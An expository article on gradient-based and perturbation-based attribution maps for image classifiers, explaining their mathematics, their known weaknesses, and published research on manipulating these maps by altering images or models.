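# Input-gradient and meaningful-perturbation attribution for image classifiers, and how it can be manipulated

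## What is an attribution map, and what counts as manipulating one?

An attribution map, often called a saliency map, is an array the size of an image that gives each pixel or region a number for its importance to an image classifier's output. Displayed as a heatmap over the image, it highlights the parts that supposedly drove that output. Two basic designs are the input gradient, which measures how sensitive the classifier's score is to each pixel, and meaningful perturbation, which finds the smallest region whose deletion makes the score fall. Since 2017, researchers have shown that someone can alter these maps, sometimes turning them into a picture of their choice, by making either a change to the image that is too small to see or a change to the model that barely affects its accuracy.

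### From pixels to class scores

An image classifier is a function that takes a list of pixel values and returns one number, called a class score or logit, for each class on a fixed list. The class with the highest score is the prediction. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size, has three values per pixel, so the input is 150,528 numbers. Most experiments on manipulated maps use networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, so these networks output 1,000 scores.

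A last step, the softmax, turns the scores into class probabilities:

$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_k \exp S_k}$$

Here $S_c$ is the score of class $c$, and the sum runs over all classes. The resulting probabilities lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. A class's score and probability can change separately. If a classifier has only two classes, with scores 5 and 3, the softmax gives the first class a probability of 0.88. Lowering the second score to 1 raises that probability to 0.98, although the first class's score hasn't changed. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, gave this as their reason for using the score when they generated images typical of a class, and they also used the score for their attribution maps. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, define the gradient map on the probability instead. "The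 gradient" can therefore mean derivatives of different quantities in different papers.

The gradient is a list of slopes, one per pixel value. Each slope gives the rate at which the output changes when that value changes slightly and the others stay fixed. For a linear classifier, $S_c(I) = w^T I + b$, the gradient is the weight vector $w$ for every image, but for a neural network it differs from image to image.

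How it differs depends on the network's building blocks. The networks in these studies mostly use ReLU units (rectified linear units), which compute $\max(z, 0)$, so a positive number passes through and a negative one becomes zero. For a given image, each unit is either on (passing its input through) or off (outputting zero). As long as no unit switches, the class score is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. The network is therefore piecewise linear, meaning that it divides the space of possible images into a vast number of flat-sided regions, with one linear formula in each. A simple example with a single input is $\max(x,0) + \max(x-1,0)$, which is continuous but has a slope that jumps from 0 to 1 at $x = 0$ and from 1 to 2 at $x = 1$.

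So two images that look the same and get nearly the same scores can lie on different sides of several borders and have quite different gradients. The flat pieces also hinder an attacker who wants to adjust a gradient map step by step, because this requires knowing how the gradient changes, and within a flat piece it does not change. Attackers therefore replace ReLU with softplus, $\frac{1}{\beta}\log(1+e^{\beta z})$, a smooth function that approximates ReLU more closely as the sharpness parameter $\beta$ grows.

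### What people want from a map

An attribution method is a function that takes a classifier $f$ and an image $x$ and returns a map $g(f, x)$ with one number per pixel. The meaning of this number varies. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, list definitions of a pixel's "contribution" that range from sensitivity to Shapley values, a way of dividing credit from game theory. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that no method is free of assumptions. They also warn against reading attributions as causal effects, which describe how the prediction would change if someone intervened on a feature.

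Users still want something close to that causal reading. Zhou and colleagues imagine a network that learns to detect cancer from X-rays taken at a general hospital and a cancer centre. The cancer centre puts a small timestamp in the corner of its images, and the network may learn to use it. Developers who know about the timestamp can compare images with and without it. A map looks useful for artefacts nobody has thought of, because developers cannot run that comparison for them.

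In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined a Fisher vector model, an older, non-neural type of classifier, that recognised horses with excellent test accuracy. They used layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output backwards through the model and divides it among the pixels. The maps highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures carried a source tag. Cutting out the tag weakened the "horse" decision considerably, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the model's answer from "car" to "horse". A neural network trained for the same task relied on the horse and rider, but *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) describes another neural network that uses Chinese-character watermarks to recognise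 cartons.

The medical case also has a real example. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks on chest X-rays using the methods of recent publications and found that they lost half their predictive performance on images from other hospital systems. The networks' attribution maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often also highlighted the laterality markers, the letters on an X-ray that distinguish left from right. When the researchers swapped these markers between positive and negative images, the predictions shifted more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. As with the horses, the maps gave researchers reason to suspect a shortcut, and editing the images confirmed it with stronger evidence than the maps alone could provide.

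Not every user will take that second step. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) describes a doctor who uses the map of a malignant pathology image to choose a biopsy site. *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (Heo, Joo and Moon, 2019) describes a regulator who inspects the maps of an income-prediction model to see whether it uses race, and a developer who would rather hide the bias than remove it. The developer has a motive to mislead the regulator, but the doctor can be misled without any adversary, since a measurement error might disturb the map.

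### What can change, and what has to stay the same

Since a map is $g(f, x)$, an attacker who leaves the attribution method alone can alter the image $x$ or the model $f$. Baniecki and Biecek (2023), in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, a survey of the field, write the two cases in roughly this form:

- Input manipulation replaces $x$ by a similar image $x'$ such that $f(x') \approx f(x)$ but $g(f, x') \neq g(f, x)$.
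- Model manipulation replaces $f$ by a model $f'$ such that $f'(x) \approx f(x)$ but $g(f', x) \neq g(f, x)$, for every image $x$ in the data set.

The first needs a fresh computation for each image. The second happens once and then affects the maps of images that the attacker has never seen. (Backdoor attacks combine them: the attacker changes the model in advance and a pattern in the image sets off the effect.)

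Papers differ on how closely outputs must match to satisfy "$\approx$". Ghorbani and colleagues require only that the predicted label stay the same, so the underlying probabilities may change. *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues, 2019) is stricter and requires the network's entire output to stay approximately constant. For a changed model, Heo and colleagues use overall accuracy, which is looser than the survey's formula because two models can be equally accurate and err on different images.

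Zhang and colleagues drop the requirement. They start from adversarial examples, which are slightly altered images that a classifier mislabels. These images tend to have odd-looking maps, so a person who checks the maps could detect them. The attack therefore pushes both the prediction towards a chosen class and the map towards a chosen map, usually that of the untouched image, so the manipulation succeeds when the map has *not* visibly changed.

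Attackers also differ in how they want to change the map. A manipulation is untargeted if any different map will do, and targeted if the attacker wants a particular map chosen in advance. (In the older literature on adversarial examples, "targeted" refers to a chosen class.) Some attacks fall between the two. Ghorbani and colleagues lower the importance of the top-ranked pixels in one attack, shift the map's centre of mass as far as possible in another, and concentrate importance in a chosen region, without fixing the rest of the map, in a third. Dombrowski and colleagues describe this work as untargeted, which fits the first two attacks better than the third.

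| Work | What changes | Aim for the map | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghorbani and colleagues | image | a different map, or more importance in a chosen region | same label |
| Zhang and colleagues | image | a chosen map, usually that of the untouched image | moved to a chosen class |
| Heo and colleagues | model | importance away from the object, or the maps of two classes swapped | accuracy nearly the same |
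| Dombrowski and colleagues | image | a chosen map, such as that of another image | whole output nearly the same |

The results of these and later papers differ on these points, and success in one row does not imply success in another. An attacker who may change the prediction has more freedom than one who must keep the whole output unchanged.

### Access, and the images a classifier never meets

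Most of the early attacks assume white-box access, meaning that the attacker has the classifier's architecture and parameters and full knowledge of the attribution method. With this access, the attacker can compute how the map responds to each pixel and adjust the image accordingly. Zhang and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that an outsider who can only query a model can train a substitute and attack that, though they left testing this to later work. Baniecki and Biecek report that other researchers have since found attacks that need no access to the model's internals.

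To manipulate a model, an attacker must be able to change its weights, not just have knowledge of it. *A simple defense against adversarial attacks on heatmap explanations* (2020) considers an attacker who can alter only the input more realistic. That seems right for outsiders, but it does not cover the regulator's problem, where the developer is the attacker.

Input manipulation is limited in size, often by a cap $\epsilon$ on how much any single pixel value may change. A change within the cap can be invisible and still produce an image that no camera would. Nearly all possible arrays of 150,528 values look like static, and the images that resemble the training and test data form a thin set among them, called the data manifold. A few kinds of change to a photograph, such as softer light or a turned head, produce another plausible photograph, but most others produce an image off the manifold.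 Training examples all lie on the manifold, so training does little to determine how the classifier behaves elsewhere. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, similarly observe that the inputs that trigger a network's strangest outputs almost never occur in normal operation, though some of them look natural.

### How to tell whether two maps differ

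Papers compare maps by eye and by number. The usual measures are these:

- L1 distance adds up the absolute differences between two maps, pixel by pixel, often divided by the number of pixels.
- Intersection over union applies a threshold to each map and divides the number of pixels highlighted in both by the number highlighted in at least one.
- Pearson correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the values of one map follow a straight-line function of the values of the other.
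- Rank correlation, in Spearman's version, does the same with each pixel's rank in place of its value.
- Structural similarity compares two maps patch by patch in brightness, contrast and pattern, and equals 1 for identical maps.

These measures can disagree. Doubling every value in a map leaves both correlations with the original at 1, but the L1 distance may be large. Rank correlation gives thousands of faint background pixels the same weight as the bright ones, so it can drop sharply even when the spot that a viewer notices stays in place. Ghorbani and colleagues report both rank correlation and how many of the top $k$ pixels remain in the top $k$ after the manipulation. The second measure is closer to what a viewer sees.

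### From the first maps to the first attacks

Simonyan and colleagues applied the input gradient to deep image classifiers in December 2013, and Fong and Vedaldi introduced meaningful perturbation in April 2017. Baniecki and Biecek count the October 2017 paper by Ghorbani and colleagues as the first to propose an adversarial attack on such explanations. In December 2018, Zhang and colleagues published attacks on meaningful perturbation and other methods. Heo and colleagues introduced model manipulation in February 2019, and Dombrowski and colleagues added their geometric account in June. Researchers were also working on defences by July 2020, when *A simple defense against adversarial attacks on heatmap explanations* appeared.

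## How does an input gradient become a map of important pixels?

Simonyan and colleagues wanted to rank the pixels of an image by their influence on the score of one class. In a linear classifier, the weights provide this ranking because the score responds most to the pixels with the largest weights. A deep network has no fixed weight from each pixel to the score, but very close to a given image it behaves like a linear classifier. The method finds the weights of that linear classifier and displays them as a picture.

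### From slopes to a picture

The substitute is the first-order Taylor expansion of the class score, which is the linear function with the same value and the same slopes as $S_c$ at the image $I_0$:

$$S_c(I) \approx S_c(I_0) + w^T(I - I_0), \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

The vector $w$ is the input gradient. In a network of ReLU units, the formula is exact until a change to the image switches some unit on or off. Beyond that point it may be inaccurate, so $w$ describes the effect of small changes to the image but may be a poor guide to the effect of large ones, such as removing the object.

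Backpropagation, the procedure also used to train networks, computes all of $w$ with one run forwards and one run backwards. Finding $w$ by trial would mean changing each of the 150,528 values of a colour image separately and running the network each time. The forward pass computes the score and records which ReLU units are on. The backward pass starts with the number 1 at the chosen class's score and applies the chain rule layer by layer. At each layer it multiplies the signal by the layer's weights, lets it through the units that were on and stops it at the units that were off. The numbers that reach the pixels are the derivatives that make up $w$.

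A colour pixel has three derivatives, one per channel, and the map needs one number. Simonyan and colleagues take the largest absolute value:

$$M_{ij} = \max_{k} \left| w_{ij,k} \right|$$

Here $i$ and $j$ give the pixel's row and column, and $k$ runs over red, green and blue. A pixel with derivatives 0.02, −0.05 and 0.01 gets the value 0.05. This step discards the sign, so a bright spot means the score is sensitive there, but a viewer can't tell whether more green would raise or lower the score. For their published pictures, the researchers also averaged the maps from ten cropped and mirrored versions of each image.

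The map uses the gradient of the class score before the softmax, not of the class probability, because the probability also depends on the other classes' scores. The slope of the probability would also shrink whenever the network is confident. In a two-class classifier, the slope of the probability $P$ with respect to its own class score is $P(1-P)$, which is 0.25 when $P$ is 0.5 and about 0.01 when $P$ is 0.99. The score avoids both problems, but it can change without affecting any probability if every class's score changes by the same amount.

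Simonyan and colleagues also interpret the pixels with the largest derivatives in the map as those that need the smallest change to move the score the most. They write that "one can expect" these pixels to lie on the object. This is an expectation about trained networks that the mathematics doesn't guarantee, but they had a way to test it.

### Do the maps land on the object?

The test was the localisation task of ILSVRC-2013, that year's ImageNet competition. Entrants name up to five classes per image and draw a box around the object for each. The researchers had trained their network on class labels alone, without boxes, so the localisation is "weakly supervised".

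The researchers turned maps into boxes with GraphCut, an algorithm that separates foreground from background by colour. A map may highlight only the most distinctive part of an object, such as a dog's face, and colour helps to extend the region to the rest of the dog. They took the foreground colours from pixels above the 95th percentile of the map and the background colours from pixels below the 30th percentile. GraphCut then divided the whole image, and they drew the box around the largest connected piece of foreground. They repeated this for each of the five highest-scoring classes.

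The top-5 error on the test set was 46.4%. The winning entry, which did use supervision for localisation, reached 29.9%. Simonyan and colleagues' entry from the previous year, which used older techniques, had an error of 50.0% on the same data set despite full supervision.

The 46.4% error is a good result for a method that needs only one backward pass and no bounding-box annotations, and it shows that the gradient often indicates roughly where the object is. It is hard to tell how much of the error comes from the maps, because a wrong class also counts as an error, and the network's top-5 classification error on the validation images was 17.7%. GraphCut also contributed to some of the success.

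A more fundamental limit is that the boxes mark where the object is, while an attribution map should mark what the classifier used, and these can differ. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a cabbage butterfly on a leaf, where the leaf may also contribute to the prediction. If it does, a map that correctly highlights the leaf would get a lower localisation score. The same would happen to a map that correctly highlighted the source tag used by the horse classifier.

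### The linear classifier's unchanging map

Fong and Vedaldi base an objection on the linear classifier $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$, the case that motivated the method. Its gradient is always $w$, so a photograph of a robin and a photograph of an empty room get identical maps. The map describes the classifier but does not show what matters in either image.

Suppose, to illustrate the problem with a two-pixel image, that $f(x) = 2x_1 + x_2$. Image A has a dark first pixel and a bright second pixel, while image B has a bright first pixel and a dark second pixel.

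| Image | Score | Gradient | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = (0.1, 0.9) | 1.1 | (2, 1) | (0.2, 0.9) |
| B = (0.9, 0.1) | 1.9 | (2, 1) | (1.8, 0.1) |

In image A, the second pixel contributes 0.9 of the total score of 1.1, yet the gradient ranks the first pixel higher. Multiplying each derivative by the pixel's value gives the last column. This map changes with the image, and its entries add up to the score, minus the constant $b$ if there is one.

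Fong and Vedaldi derive the product from a question about deletion. Let a mask $m$ multiply the image pixel by pixel, so that $m_i = 1$ keeps pixel $i$ and $m_i = 0$ sets it to zero, and ask how the output responds when the mask begins to fade a pixel:

$$\left.\frac{\partial f(m \odot x)}{\partial m_i}\right|_{m = (1,\dots,1)} = x_i \, \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

The symbol $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The plain gradient measures how the output responds to changing each pixel by the same small amount, while gradient times input measures how it responds to fading each pixel by the same small percentage. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes the product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. The estimate is exact for a linear classifier.

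The objection applies only partly to deep networks, because their gradients vary from image to image. Fong and Vedaldi consider the problem "reduced but not eliminated" and think it can explain why gradient maps are so diffuse.

One weakness of the product is that a pixel with the value zero always gets zero importance. The colour that zero represents depends on how the network's designers prepare the images. Simonyan and colleagues subtracted the average training image first, so in their network a zero pixel has the average colour, whereas in other networks it is black. If black pixels are zero, the product assigns no importance to the pupil of an eye, however much the classifier depends on it. Shrikumar and colleagues found that multiplying by the input improved the maps substantially, but the multiplication also copies the photograph's contrasts into the map, so a map may look sharper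 without describing the classifier any better.

### When the slope is zero

Both maps fail when a pixel has already had its full effect. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has one input and one ReLU unit:

$$f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\, 1 - x)$$

As $x$ rises from 0 to 1, the output rises from 0 to 1. After that the network is saturated, and the output stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is therefore zero, and so is gradient times input, even though only the input could have moved the output from 0 to 1.

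Saturation is a problem for any method that tests pixels one at a time, not just for gradients. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes a network whose output is the sum of its two inputs, capped at 1. When both inputs are 1, their sum is 2, so both derivatives are zero. Setting one input to zero leaves the output at 1, so the inputs' importance shows only when both are removed. Something similar could happen in an image with two faces, where either face is enough for the class "person".

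This is also why a dark area on a gradient map is not necessarily one the classifier ignores. The map shows only that a slight change there would not matter, and the classifier could still depend on the area completely.

A remedy is to compare the image with a neutral reference image and work out which pixels account for the difference in the classifier's output. DeepLIFT, by Shrikumar and colleagues, does this by comparing each unit's activation on the image with its activation on the reference. Integrated gradients, which appears more often in the experiments on manipulation, uses ordinary gradients to make the comparison.

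### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues start from a baseline $x'$, an image that stands for the absence of anything to recognise. For photographs they use a black image. They then move in a straight line from the baseline to the real image $x$, compute the gradient at every point on the way, and average:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

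With a black baseline, the images along the path are the same photograph at different brightness levels. The average includes the slopes from before the network saturated. In the one-input example, where the baseline is 0 and the input is 2, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The average slope is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the change in the output. In the example where two inputs share a ceiling, each input gets an attribution of 0.5.

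These sums come out right because of a property called completeness:

$$\sum_i \text{IG}_i(x) = f(x) - f(x')$$

The attributions add up to the difference between the output for the image and the output for the baseline. This is the fundamental theorem of calculus, applied along the path. If the output for the baseline is close to zero, the map divides up nearly the whole output among the pixels. (Sundararajan and colleagues define the method for outputs between 0 and 1, such as class probabilities, but the formula works for class scores as well.)

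In practice, a sum over points on the path approximates the integral. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 gradient computations usually bring the total within 5% of the correct difference. Because of completeness, users can check the total against that difference and add steps if it is too far off. The method also preserves signs. In a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina, the map highlighted a few spots that appear to be lesions, with positive values around their edges and negative values inside. Taking absolute values, as in the original gradient map, would have hidden that pattern.

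Completeness fixes the total but not how to divide it, and the division depends on two choices.

One is the baseline. A pixel that has the same value in the image and the baseline gets zero, so with a black baseline the black pupil again gets zero. Sundararajan and colleagues note that random noise also contains no object, although a black baseline may give cleaner edges. Sarpong and Commey also list the average of the data, a sample from the training set and a blurred copy of the image. A baseline can have a low score for the class without being neutral. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that a tiny, carefully designed change to a picture of a microscope can produce an image that scores zero for "elephant", and a map that uses this image as its baseline may contain artefacts of it.

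The other choice is the path from the baseline to the image. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) restates the theory that any such path satisfies completeness, and that a path other than the straight line may lose only symmetry, the property that interchangeable inputs with equal values get equal credit. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that the straight line is the only single path with this property. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn report in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) that others have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they characterize integrated gradients by different sets of axioms.

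Even with a sound uniqueness proof, people could disagree about the axioms. For $f(x_1, x_2) = \min(x_1, x_2)$, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$ because the output equals $x_1$ along the whole path. The Shapley approach gives each input half, because it averages over the orders in which the inputs can be changed from their baseline values. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer "seems somewhat subjective".

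### Why gradient maps look noisy

A raw gradient map looks like a scatter of bright dots, often denser around the object but rarely confined to it. Fong and Vedaldi show maps with strong responses in parts of the image that have no apparent connection to the class. There are several possible explanations, and they could all be true.

The gradient of a ReLU network can jump at the borders between the network's flat pieces. Shrikumar and colleagues, in the DeepLIFT paper, give the example of a unit that computes $\max(0, x - 10)$. Between $x = 9.99$ and $x = 10.01$, the gradient jumps from 0 to 1, although the output rises by only 0.01. Gradient times input jumps from 0 to 10.01, and assigns −10 to the constant so that the two contributions sum to the output. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero rises smoothly from 0 to 0.01. A deep network contains many such borders. SmoothGrad tries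 to smooth out the jumps by averaging the maps of many noisy copies of an image.

*Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (2019) attributes the noise to the forward pass. It argues that the network doesn't filter out irrelevant features, so signals from a patch of background can reach the later layers, and the backward pass then traces them back to their pixels. The paper proposes Rectified Gradient, which applies a threshold at each layer of the backward pass so that only the stronger signals continue.

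Fong and Vedaldi's explanation is that a derivative measures the response to any small change to a pixel, including the many that lead off the data manifold.

Backpropagation computes the derivatives correctly, so the noise in the map reflects the score's actual slopes at that image. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) treats it as an open question whether slopes at a single point reflect features that the network has learned. Until that is settled, we can't be sure that cleaning a map removes only noise, even though it makes the map easier to read.

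### Guided backpropagation

Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), for example, got much sharper pictures in *Striving for Simplicity* with guided backpropagation, which changes only the backward-pass rule for ReLU units.

When an ordinary gradient is computed, the backward signal stops at any unit whose input was negative in the forward pass. The deconvolutional network, an earlier visualisation technique, instead stops the backward signal wherever that signal is negative, regardless of the unit's forward input. Simonyan and colleagues had shown that this is the only real difference between the deconvolutional network and the ordinary gradient. Guided backpropagation applies both rules, so a signal passes through a unit only if the unit's forward input and the backward signal are both positive. The table applies the three methods to four units.

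| Forward input of the unit | Backward signal arriving | Gradient | Deconvolutional network | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| −2 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As the second row shows, guided backpropagation discards the negative signals that come from units that lower the output, and it does so at every layer. The result is no longer the derivative of the class score or of anything else in the network. Springenberg and colleagues acknowledge this by calling the result an "imputed version" of the gradient.

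The loss is visible in the maps. Shrikumar and colleagues note in the DeepLIFT paper that the method can fail to highlight inputs that count against a class. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) applied it to a photograph of a dog and a cat. The map for "boxer" (the dog breed) looked almost the same as the map for "tiger cat". Both maps showed fine detail on both animals, so a person who saw only one would probably have found it a convincing explanation of that class.

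### Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation

Two more methods appear in the manipulation experiments. Grad-CAM stops the backward pass at the last convolutional layer, whose feature maps are small grids that record where in the image the network found each of its learned patterns. It averages the gradient of the class score (again before the softmax) over each grid to get a weight $\alpha_k$, and then adds up the grids $A^k$ with these weights and sets negative totals to zero:

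$$L = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

The map is coarse (14 by 14 cells in the networks Selvaraju and colleagues describe), and users enlarge it to the size of the image.

What Grad-CAM loses in detail it gains in separating classes, and in the same photograph its map for the cat covers the cat alone. It also localises better. On ImageNet validation images, with a widely used network called VGG-16, Selvaraju and colleagues measured a top-5 localisation error of 46.4% for Grad-CAM and 51.5% for Simonyan and colleagues' gradient method. Both used the same network with the same classification error, so the gap comes from the maps and from the way each method turns them into boxes. (The match with the 46.4% from 2013 is a coincidence, since the network and the test images differ.)

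Layer-wise relevance propagation treats the network's output as "relevance" and passes it back layer by layer, keeping the total constant. In the basic rule from *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015), each unit divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to their contributions (activation times weight) in the forward pass.

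For image A in the two-pixel example, the rule splits the score of 1.1 into 0.2 and 0.9, as does gradient times input. Shrikumar and colleagues proved in *Not Just A Black Box* that the two methods agree for every piecewise linear network, provided that the units' constants count as contributions and the rule has no extra terms for numerical stability. Without those conditions, relevance can depend on how the network is wired. Sundararajan and colleagues built two small networks that give equal outputs for every input, and layer-wise relevance propagation assigned them different attributions, while integrated gradients assigned them the same ones.

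## How does meaningful perturbation find the region that matters?

An input gradient measures how a classifier's output responds to small changes of every kind, including many that no user would ask about. Meaningful perturbation uses one chosen kind of change, which is deleting parts of the image, usually by blurring them. It searches for the smallest deletion that makes the class probability drop sharply. The deleted region is the explanation, and anyone can check it by repeating the deletion and running the classifier again.

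### An explanation as a testable rule

Fong and Vedaldi define an explanation as a rule that predicts how a classifier responds to certain inputs. One rule for a robin classifier is that it outputs "yes" exactly when the image shows a robin. Another is that rotating an image leaves the output unchanged. Both rules will have exceptions, and the share of images on which a rule fails measures how unfaithful it is. A rule can therefore be shown to be wrong, unlike a heatmap judged only by how convincing it looks.

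A rule can also be accurate and say nothing. "Rotations of up to θ degrees don't change the answer" is always true when θ is zero, so a useful search looks for the largest θ at which the rule still holds. In general, the search for a rule $Q$ about a classifier $f$ balances two quantities:

$$\min_{Q}\ \lambda R(Q) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(Q(x_i; f), x_i, f\big)$$

$L$ is the rule's error on image $x_i$. $R(Q)$ is small for rules that are simple or informative, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of $R(Q)$.

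The gradient also fits this scheme, as a rule that predicts the output for all images close to the original. Someone who asks which regions a classifier used is interested in a narrower set of changes, those that delete parts of the image. A classifier that labels an image "robin" should keep doing so as parts of the image are deleted, until the deletion reaches the bird.

### Three ways to delete

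Pixels have no value that means "absent", so something has to replace the deleted content. Fong and Vedaldi consider a constant colour, random noise and blur. Let the mask $m$ be 1 where a pixel stays and 0 where it goes, and let $\Phi(x_0; m)$ be the altered image. For a constant colour or noise, its value at pixel $u$ lies between a replacement $r(u)$ and the original:

$$\Phi(x_0; m)(u) = r(u) + m(u)\,\big(x_0(u) - r(u)\big)$$

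The replacement is either one average colour for the whole image or noise drawn separately for each pixel. Blur uses the surrounding pixels instead:

$$\Phi(x_0; m)(u) = \sum_v g_{\sigma(u)}(v-u)\,x_0(v), \qquad \sigma(u) = \sigma_0\,(1-m(u))$$

Here $g_\sigma$ is a set of bell-shaped weights of width $\sigma$ that add up to 1, so a deleted pixel becomes a weighted average of its neighbours. The maximum width $\sigma_0$ is 10 pixels, which blurs an image heavily. (The 2017 paper prints the width as $\sigma_0 m(u)$, which would blur exactly the pixels that the first formula keeps. The successor paper by Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, has $1-m(u)$, as here.)

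None of the three is neutral. Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, point out that a patch of constant green may count as evidence for grass, and so raise the probability of classes that often appear with grass, such as "giraffe". Blur adds less evidence of its own, but it leaves broad shapes visible, and a seashore or a mountain range consists mainly of those. Sarpong and Commey list off-manifold perturbations among the common failure modes of attribution methods, and a photograph with a grey hole in it is one example. If the probability falls, the cause may be the missing content or the odd-looking hole.

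Fong and Vedaldi want changes that resemble plausible imaging effects, and they use blur by default.

### The deletion game and the preservation game

The "deletion game" looks for the smallest deletion that destroys the prediction:

$$m^* = \arg\min_{m}\ \lambda\,\|1-m\|_1 + f_c(\Phi(x_0; m))$$

The term $\|1-m\|_1$ adds up how much the mask deletes, and $f_c$ is the classifier's output for class $c$, in practice the class probability. The "preservation game" looks for the smallest region that keeps the prediction alive:

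$$m^* = \arg\min_{m}\ \lambda\,\|m\|_1 - f_c(\Phi(x_0; m))$$

The deletion and preservation games can give different answers for the same classifier and image. Suppose an image has two informative patches, and the classifier outputs 1 if at least one is present and 0 otherwise. Let the penalty be 0.1 for each patch deleted in the deletion game or kept in the preservation game.

| Patches left | Output | Deletion cost | Preservation cost |
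|---|---|---|---|
| both | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0.2 − 1 = −0.8 |
| one | 1 | 0.1 + 1 = 1.1 | 0.1 − 1 = −0.9 |
| none | 0 | 0.2 + 0 = 0.2 | 0 − 0 = 0 |

The deletion game removes both patches, giving an objective value of 0.2. The preservation game keeps only one, giving a value of −0.9, and the objective doesn't determine which. A viewer who sees a preservation mask on the left patch could easily conclude, wrongly, that the classifier ignores the right one. If the classifier needed both patches, preservation would keep both, and deletion would remove one at random.

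This example resembles the saturated network with two inputs in the previous section, where every derivative was zero. Deletion gets the right answer because it tests the patches together, but the search for that answer still uses gradients. If the search started from the intact image and used a constant replacement colour, its first step would use gradient times input, with the input measured from that colour instead of from zero. But after each step the method recomputes the gradient on the partly deleted image, where derivatives that were zero may no longer be zero. Because it needs these derivatives, the method works only for differentiable classifiers, although Fong and Vedaldi speak of black boxes.

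A search that moves in small steps can also get stuck. In the table, deleting one patch raises the cost from 1 to 1.1, and only deleting the second as well lowers it to 0.2. Fong and Vedaldi therefore start with a mask that already deletes part of the image, rather than with the intact image. This mask is the smallest centred disc whose deletion has 99% of the effect of blurring the whole image. It removes most of the evidence at the outset, and the search can then restore what it did not need to delete.

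### Masks that trip the network

As written, the deletion game often finds a mask that doesn't hide the object. In one of Fong and Vedaldi's examples, the mask adds structured swirls along the rim of a cup. In another, which perturbs the image with a constant colour, it draws sharp artefacts in the sky and leaves a pole in place. Dabkowski and Gal show a tabby cat that the classifier no longer recognises after a mask has changed the picture almost imperceptibly.

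The area penalty does little to prevent adversarial masks. A mask for an image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 values, and fading every pixel by 1% incurs the same penalty as deleting about 500 pixels, or 1% of the image. For that small penalty, the optimiser can form a fine pattern that exploits the network's weaknesses, as in an adversarial example. Such a mask satisfies the objective and reveals something about the network, but Fong and Vedaldi want to describe how the network behaves in normal operation.

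The result also depends on which output the mask is optimized to change. The deletion game lowers a class probability, and a mask can do this by strengthening a rival class. Żołna, Geras and Cho (2018), in *Classifier-Agnostic Saliency Map Extraction*, worried about masks that merely turn one breed of dog into another, so they sought masks that make the classifier uncertain among all classes.

Fong and Vedaldi restrict the mask in three ways. They optimise a coarse grid of 28 by 28 values and enlarge it eightfold with smoothing, which leaves 784 numbers to adjust and makes fine patterns impossible. They add a total-variation penalty, a charge for differences between neighbouring mask values. And they apply the mask with small random shifts, so that a pattern that works only in perfect alignment with the image loses its effect. The full objective is

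$$\min_{m}\ \lambda_1 \|1-m\|_1 + \lambda_2 \sum_u \|\nabla m(u)\|_\beta^\beta + \mathbb{E}_\tau\big[f_c(\Phi(x_0(\cdot - \tau), M))\big]$$

where $M$ is the enlarged mask, $\nabla m(u)$ contains the differences between neighbouring values at $u$, and $\mathbb{E}_\tau$ averages over the random shifts $\tau$. The exponent $\beta$ is 3 by default, so abrupt edges cost more than gradual ones. A jump from 0 to 1 between two neighbours adds 1 to the sum, but the same rise in four equal steps adds only $4 \times (1/4)^3 = 1/16$.

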